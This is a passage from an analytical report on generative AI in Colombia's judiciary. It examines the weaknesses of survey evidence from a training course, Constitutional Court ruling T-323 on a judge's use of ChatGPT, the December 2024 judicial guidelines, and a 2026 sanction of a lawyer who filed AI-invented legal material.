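Gutiérrez and Peralta acknowledge the weaknesses of their design. They had no control group, so they cannot say how the same people would have changed over those months without the course. They relied on self-reported answers. Only 58 per cent of those enrolled answered the second questionnaire, and the responses carried no identifier linking each person's two sets of answers. Without one, they could not use McNemar's test, a standard method for before-and-after data that counts how many people switched from no to yes and how many switched the other way. They therefore write in the working paper that the data allow only hypotheses about the effects of the course, but in its summary they go further and suggest that formal training increases responsible use.

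A rough calculation, which neither paper makes, shows that the missing answers could account for the whole increase. At the start, 26 per cent of 1,391 people, or about 362, had used generative AI for work. At the end, 44 per cent of 824 people, or about 363, had done so. The percentage rose by 18 points, but the number of users stayed about the same. This would happen if nobody on the course changed their habits and all 567 people missing from the second survey were non-users.

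That extreme case is unlikely. Most of the missing people, at least 400 or so, earned a certificate but did not fill in an optional form, and some of them must have used chatbots. If the missing people had been users at half the average rate, their absence would have raised the figure from 26 to about 35 per cent, and the course may well explain the other nine points. The Council's survey weakly supports this, since only 29 per cent of its respondents used AI for work in July, and a general surge in use that spring should have shown up there too.

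The rise in awareness of risk, from 77 to 89 per cent, could more easily be the result of people not answering the second questionnaire. If about four in ten of those people had seen no risk or been unsure, compared with a little over two in ten of everyone at the start, the figure would have risen this much without anyone changing their mind. A difference of that size is plausible because people who are less engaged with a subject are less likely to answer a second questionnaire about it.

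Both papers also report that daily use of AI tools rose from 5 to 17 per cent, which would mean an increase from about 75 people to about 140. Missing answers could not explain that increase, but the 17 per cent is probably mislabelled. If it is counted as daily use, the categories of work use at the end of the course add up to 39 per cent, but the text gives 56 per cent, and 44 per cent used chatbots alone. The total comes to 56 per cent if the 17 per cent refers to people who used AI only outside work. Daily use would then be about 7 per cent, or some 57 people, fewer than at the start.

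About 516 people rated their familiarity with AI as moderate or higher at the start, and about 703 did at the end. Even if every missing person had given a low rating, at least about 180 of the others must have raised theirs. The number who reported checking and correcting rose less, from about 224 to 251.

Self-selection limits all three surveys. Staff chose whether to take the course and whether to answer, and those who enrolled were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. The working paper reports a margin of error of 1.67 per cent for the Council's survey. That figure would be correct for a random sample of this size, but the 3,152 respondents were volunteers, who may differ from the other 92 per cent of staff by far more.

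### Familiarity and literacy

The rise in familiarity from 37 to 85 per cent is the most solid result in the surveys, but it is only indirect evidence of digital literacy. Respondents rated, from one to five, how familiar they were with AI and how it works, and they could be expected to rate themselves higher after 50 hours of classes. Feeling familiar with a tool is not literacy in Gutiérrez's sense. Padilla, for example, would probably have called himself fairly familiar with ChatGPT, even though he wrongly thought it compiled texts from the internet.

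The first survey offers weak evidence that people who are more familiar with AI are not always more careful with it. Participants who worked for the Superior Council rated their familiarity highest of any group, yet 9 per cent of the chatbot users among them used answers unchecked, compared with 3 per cent or less in the ordinary and administrative courts. Men were about three times as likely as women to call themselves very familiar with AI, and twice as likely to skip checking. Only about 19 people in the whole survey admitted to using answers unchecked, so the differences in checking are based on very few people.

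The reports of checking have a similar weakness, because by June every participant knew which answer the teachers would approve of. In the closing questionnaire, unlike the opening one, participants also had to describe three good practices for using chatbots before answering questions about their own habits.

Neither questionnaire included questions with right or wrong answers. Researchers could easily have used the Cartagena ruling to test directly whether staff check legal claims. They could have given staff the claim that Law 1753 of 2015 exempts autistic children from fees, asked them to draft a paragraph on it, and counted how many looked up the law.

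## Court rulings, guidelines and later misuse, August 2024 to late 2026

While Gutiérrez and his colleagues were teaching the 2024 course, the Constitutional Court was reviewing the Cartagena ruling. One selection panel had declined the case in April 2023, and another took it in June only after two magistrates and the national ombudsman insisted. The Court then collected evidence from universities, public bodies, civil-society groups, OpenAI and Padilla.

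Some of the replies showed how little the authorities knew. In August 2023, seven months after Padilla's ruling made international news, the Superior Council told the Court that it knew of no Colombian court that used generative AI. It also had no guidelines, training or way of monitoring use. By January 2024 it had found isolated uses but no statistics were available. A few weeks later, about a quarter of the staff starting the course said they had used generative AI for work.

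### Had the judge already decided?

In ruling T-323 of 2 August 2024, three magistrates of the Corte Constitucional asked whether Padilla had breached due process, in particular the guarantee of the *juez natural*. This is the right to have a case decided by the judge the law assigns to it. If ChatGPT had in effect decided the appeal, the family and the insurer had been denied that right.

The answer depended on whether Padilla had made up his mind before he consulted the chatbot. The Court relied on the layout of his ruling and on his sworn statement. The ruling has eleven numbered headings. Padilla stated his position under the eighth, the law under the ninth and the precedent under the tenth. Under the eleventh, he found that the fees were a barrier to health care before announcing that he would use AI. In his sworn statement, he said that he alone had made the decision and that he had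 used ChatGPT as one might search a library catalogue. He called its answers "doctrine without scholars".

Neither piece of evidence is strong on timing. A judge can consult a chatbot early in a case and paste its answers into the ruling at the end, and the statement came from the person with the most to lose. A chat log or a dated draft would have been better, but the Court cited neither. Its conclusion is still reasonable, because Padilla's own grounds were enough to support the result.

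The Court held that the ruling was fully valid and did not breach due process. This holding is hard to reconcile with Gutiérrez's claim that the answers were "determinant". The magistrates nevertheless called Padilla's use of ChatGPT improper because he had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility, though he had respected privacy by typing in nothing about the child or the parties. Daniel Cortés, who intervened on the mother's side, had proposed that the Court confirm the result and annul only the reasoning taken from ChatGPT, but the Court did not adopt this proposal.

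### The Court's criticisms of Padilla

Padilla swore that he had verified the information, but ChatGPT had cited the wrong statute for the fee exemption, and the error appeared in his ruling. He also told the Court that the chatbot's answers had matched the Court's case law on fees, which probably explains why he missed the error. He seems to have checked whether the conclusion was right but not whether the cited law supported it. Training could address this mistake directly, because people who understand how LLMs work know that a correct conclusion can come with a false source.

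The Court required more transparency than Gutiérrez, whose standards Padilla's disclosure had met. It held that, besides printing the questions and answers, a judge must tell the parties about the tool, explain its capabilities and limits, say why he or she is competent to use it, show what part the output plays in the decision, and justify the need for the tool.

The Court based part of this criticism on an experiment. On 8 March 2024 an assistant magistrate put Padilla's questions to ChatGPT 3.5 again, accidentally leaving one out. When asked in Padilla's words whether an autistic child was exempt from the fees, the chatbot replied that this varied by country. When the user claimed to be a Colombian judge, it cited Law 100 of 1993 and said that an exemption could depend on the type of disability and the family's means. Neither answer mentioned Law 1753. Each version was run only once, so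 chance or an update to the model could explain some of the differences, but the added context is the obvious reason the second answer was about Colombia.

The experiment also raises doubt about whether Padilla's disclosure was complete. None of his four published questions mentions Colombia, but the answers he printed do. The Colombian term for the fees, *cuotas moderadoras*, may have led ChatGPT to mention the country, or Padilla may have typed something beforehand that he did not publish. The Court concluded only that his account of how he had used the tool was incomplete.

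The magistrates were less careful with some of their other evidence. They asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judgment, and when it answered no, they concluded that the tool "knows its limitations". But that answer is generated text like any other, and Gutiérrez's test had already shown that ChatGPT's statements about its own reliability are poor evidence. They also repeated a claim from one of the submissions that about 62 per cent of the information on the internet is unreliable, unverified or possibly false. Although the ruling is about verifying sources, its footnote for this figure gives only the home page of Ireland's statistics office, so readers cannot check it.

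Under the Court's most useful rule for working judges, a judge may ask a general chatbot for descriptive information, such as what autism is or which sources to consult on the health rights of autistic children, but must treat the answer as risky. The judge may not ask it how to resolve a case. Padilla's question about whether judges should grant *tutelas* in such cases clearly breaks this rule, but Quiñones's question about what an avatar is does not.

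### What Gutiérrez and others told the Court

Gutiérrez and Lorena Flórez Rojas sent the Court a joint submission in January 2024. They advised against freely accessible tools such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, which they considered unreliable, and warned that the harms of using tools not built for courts could far outweigh the benefits. They said that many judges and clerks lacked the training to write good prompts, and that checking the output could increase the workload. They also raised a concern absent from Gutiérrez's 2023 essays, that lawyers who learned how a court's model responded to certain words could draft their claims to suit it, putting people without such lawyers at a disadvantage.

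An earlier submission from the Universidad de los Andes had listed his four standards as duties for judges. He and Flórez Rojas probably wrote it, since a later submission by other groups refers to the pair's contribution to that first round. The university's submission advised judges not to use general chatbots when preparing decisions, but it opposed a ban and asked for guidelines to help each judge decide whether a tool was suitable.

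The digital-rights foundation Karisma and another civil-society group, El Veinte, also opposed a ban, but for a different reason. Their submission (Karisma and El Veinte, 2024) treated the case as part of the wider digitalisation of Colombian justice. According to the Court's summary, they argued that nobody could enforce a ban and that judges would respond by hiding their use of AI, which would make bad decisions harder to detect. They thought existing disciplinary law could deal with most misuse. Agneris Sampieri, an expert who sent the Court a report by the digital-rights organisation Access Now, took a stricter view than Gutiérrez. She thought LLMs were too unreliable for any use in courts, because staff would have to assume that any footnote might be false, and checking them all would defeat the purpose of using LLMs.

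The Court agreed with Gutiérrez on training, verification, suitability and the risk of extra work, but it was more lenient than he was about the tools. It did not advise judges against any named chatbot, and it allowed them to use AI for administration, to support judicial work, and to correct and summarise texts. It also praised Padilla for acting innovatively and honestly. Its view that a ban would be "naive" was close to Karisma's.

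### The orders

The Court set out twelve principles for judicial staff: transparency, responsibility, privacy, no substitution of human reasoning, rigorous verification, risk prevention, equality, human control, ethical self-regulation, adherence to good practice, continuous monitoring, and suitability. They overlap considerably, since "responsibility" already requires training and verification. The Court extended the effects of its ruling beyond the parties and told staff to apply its criteria until official guidelines existed.

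It gave the Superior Council four months from notification to issue those guidelines. It also ordered the Council to send the ruling to every court in the country and to continue training staff in the basics of AI, including its risks and benefits. The training was to become part of the course for people competing to enter the judiciary. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024), dated 23 September, sent the ruling to judicial staff with a plain-language guide. The Council had also begun workshops where staff could try tools such as Copilot.

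### The Agreement of December 2024

The guidelines followed on 16 December 2024, and the Council made them compulsory for magistrates, judges and all other judicial staff. An English version is available as the Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024), "Higher Council" being another translation of the same body's name. It divides permitted uses into three groups, with more demanding conditions as the tool gets closer to the decision:

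- **Administrative work**, such as drafting emails, translating documents and preparing presentations.
- **Uses that need detailed review**, such as searching for case law, summarising judgments, transcribing hearings and improving the wording of a decision.
- **Uses that need special transparency, accountability and privacy**, such as summarising testimony, simulating possible decisions and helping with the reasons for a ruling.

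Arithmetic is in the last group, which makes sense for the chatbots of 2023 but less so for current ones.

The Council adopted the more permissive of Gutiérrez's two 2023 rules by allowing staff to search for case law with AI if they review the results. Article 6 keeps a weak form of the stricter rule, which made LLMs a last resort. Staff must consider whether a safer or more reliable tool could do the job, but they do not have to choose it.

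Under Article 8, staff should avoid the free versions of general or commercial chatbots. This mainly protects confidentiality and does little to prevent false answers, since a paid chatbot can also invent a court ruling. The same article protects confidentiality more directly by forbidding staff to enter personal or confidential data into any tool that keeps, shares or trains on it.

For the second and third groups of uses, staff also may not use tools if they cannot find out where the training data came from. Gutiérrez and Flórez Rojas had recommended something similar to the Court and complained that OpenAI was opaque about its data. Read literally, the rule would exclude most commercial chatbots, including paid versions, because their developers publish little about training data. A clerk probably could not comply with it and still use AI to look for case law unless the Council supplied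 a suitable tool.

The Agreement is also unclear about legal reasoning. Article 4 permits "assistance with decisions" on standardised and recurring legal problems, such as the Cartagena dispute. Article 8 forbids staff to use AI to assess evidence, examine facts or solve legal problems. The two articles are compatible if AI only helps with a draft after the judge has solved the problem, but the Agreement does not state this explicitly. Article 8 would, however, clearly forbid the Pereira magistrates' question to ChatGPT about a driver's responsibility for a death.

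The table compares the ruling and the Agreement with the four standards that Gutiérrez proposed in 2023.

| Gutiérrez, 2023 | Ruling T-323 | Agreement of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Informed use: know the tool, its limits and whether it fits the task | Have training, explain one's competence in the decision, and justify the tool's suitability | Have training, learn the tool's limits, read its terms and assess whether it fits the task |
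| Transparent use: disclose the tool | Tell the parties, describe the tool and justify the need for it | State the tool, model, provider, date, purpose and prompts |
| Ethical use: mark the AI's text | Show where the output appears in the decision | Mark the text with quotation marks, bold, italics or similar |
| Responsible use: check the output and report the check | Verify the information, account for its origin and state any inconsistency found | Verify that the output is true, relevant and sufficient; no express duty to report the check |

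The main gap, shown in the last row, is that judges need not record which statutes or judgments they opened to check a chatbot's answer, although they must now record the date they used it and even declare that they have read its terms of use. Padilla's case shows why this matters, because he left no record of his corroboration.

The Agreement improves on the 2024 course in one respect. Article 13 requires the judicial school to include "evaluation mechanisms" in its training plan and to consider people's jobs and levels of knowledge. If these mechanisms include practical tests, the school could find out whether staff can spot a false citation, which the surveys never measured.

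### UNESCO's guidelines

Gutiérrez also prepared the first draft of UNESCO's guidelines on AI in courts. He and Flórez Rojas told the Constitutional Court that the Universidad de los Andes was preparing them for UNESCO. The guidelines were meant to recommend some uses of AI to judges, prosecutors, lawyers and researchers, and advise against others. UNESCO consulted on the draft in 2024 and completed the final text, which has 15 principles, in late 2025.

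This work also reached Colombia before it was finished. The Superior Council formed an alliance with UNESCO in October 2024, and the preamble to the Agreement acknowledges UNESCO's feedback and its draft principles. Gutiérrez's ideas could therefore have influenced the Agreement through UNESCO as well as through the Court's ruling. The Agreement includes the phrase "informed use", which was one of his four standards. But many other people took part in the Council's workshops, and duties to disclose and verify were already common in AI guidance, so it is impossible to say how much of the text is due to him.

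### A lawyer's invented material

In the clearest Colombian example of misuse after the Agreement, the civil chamber of the Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer for filing non-existent, AI-generated legal material without checking it (order AC739-2026). He had submitted it in an extraordinary application for review, which asked to reopen a final judgment by the superior court of Villavicencio. El Cronista's headline, *La Corte Suprema falló en contra de los empleados que utilizan ChatGPT*, misleadingly presents the order as a ruling against employees who use ChatGPT at work.

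That failure could have come from ignorance or haste, and El Cronista's account does not make clear which. Lawyers who do not know that chatbots invent law need training, while those who know and file the document anyway need more time or a stronger deterrent. By 2026 ignorance was a weaker excuse than it had been for Padilla, because the Constitutional Court had described the problem at length in T-323, using the example of *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which a court sanctioned lawyers for citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. But the circular and the judicial school's courses were for court staff, and the Agreement binds only court staff, serving as guidance for other participants in the justice system.

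Better knowledge of LLMs does not solve the problem of concealment. Padilla was open about using ChatGPT, and he told the Constitutional Court that he stopped using it after people criticised him on social media. Other judges could have learned from this that it is safer not to disclose their use. The Agreement may have added to the incentive to conceal, because anyone who still uses a free chatbot to help prepare a decision must name it in the file under article 10, and by doing so admits to a breach of article 8.

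The Court had urged the Council to find the cases in which staff had used AI in their decisions. Under the Agreement, the Council's technology unit periodically gathers information from managers and users, and staff report suspected malfunctions. Both methods depend on people being willing to say what they have done. The Agreement does not provide for inspecting decisions and sets no penalties of its own.
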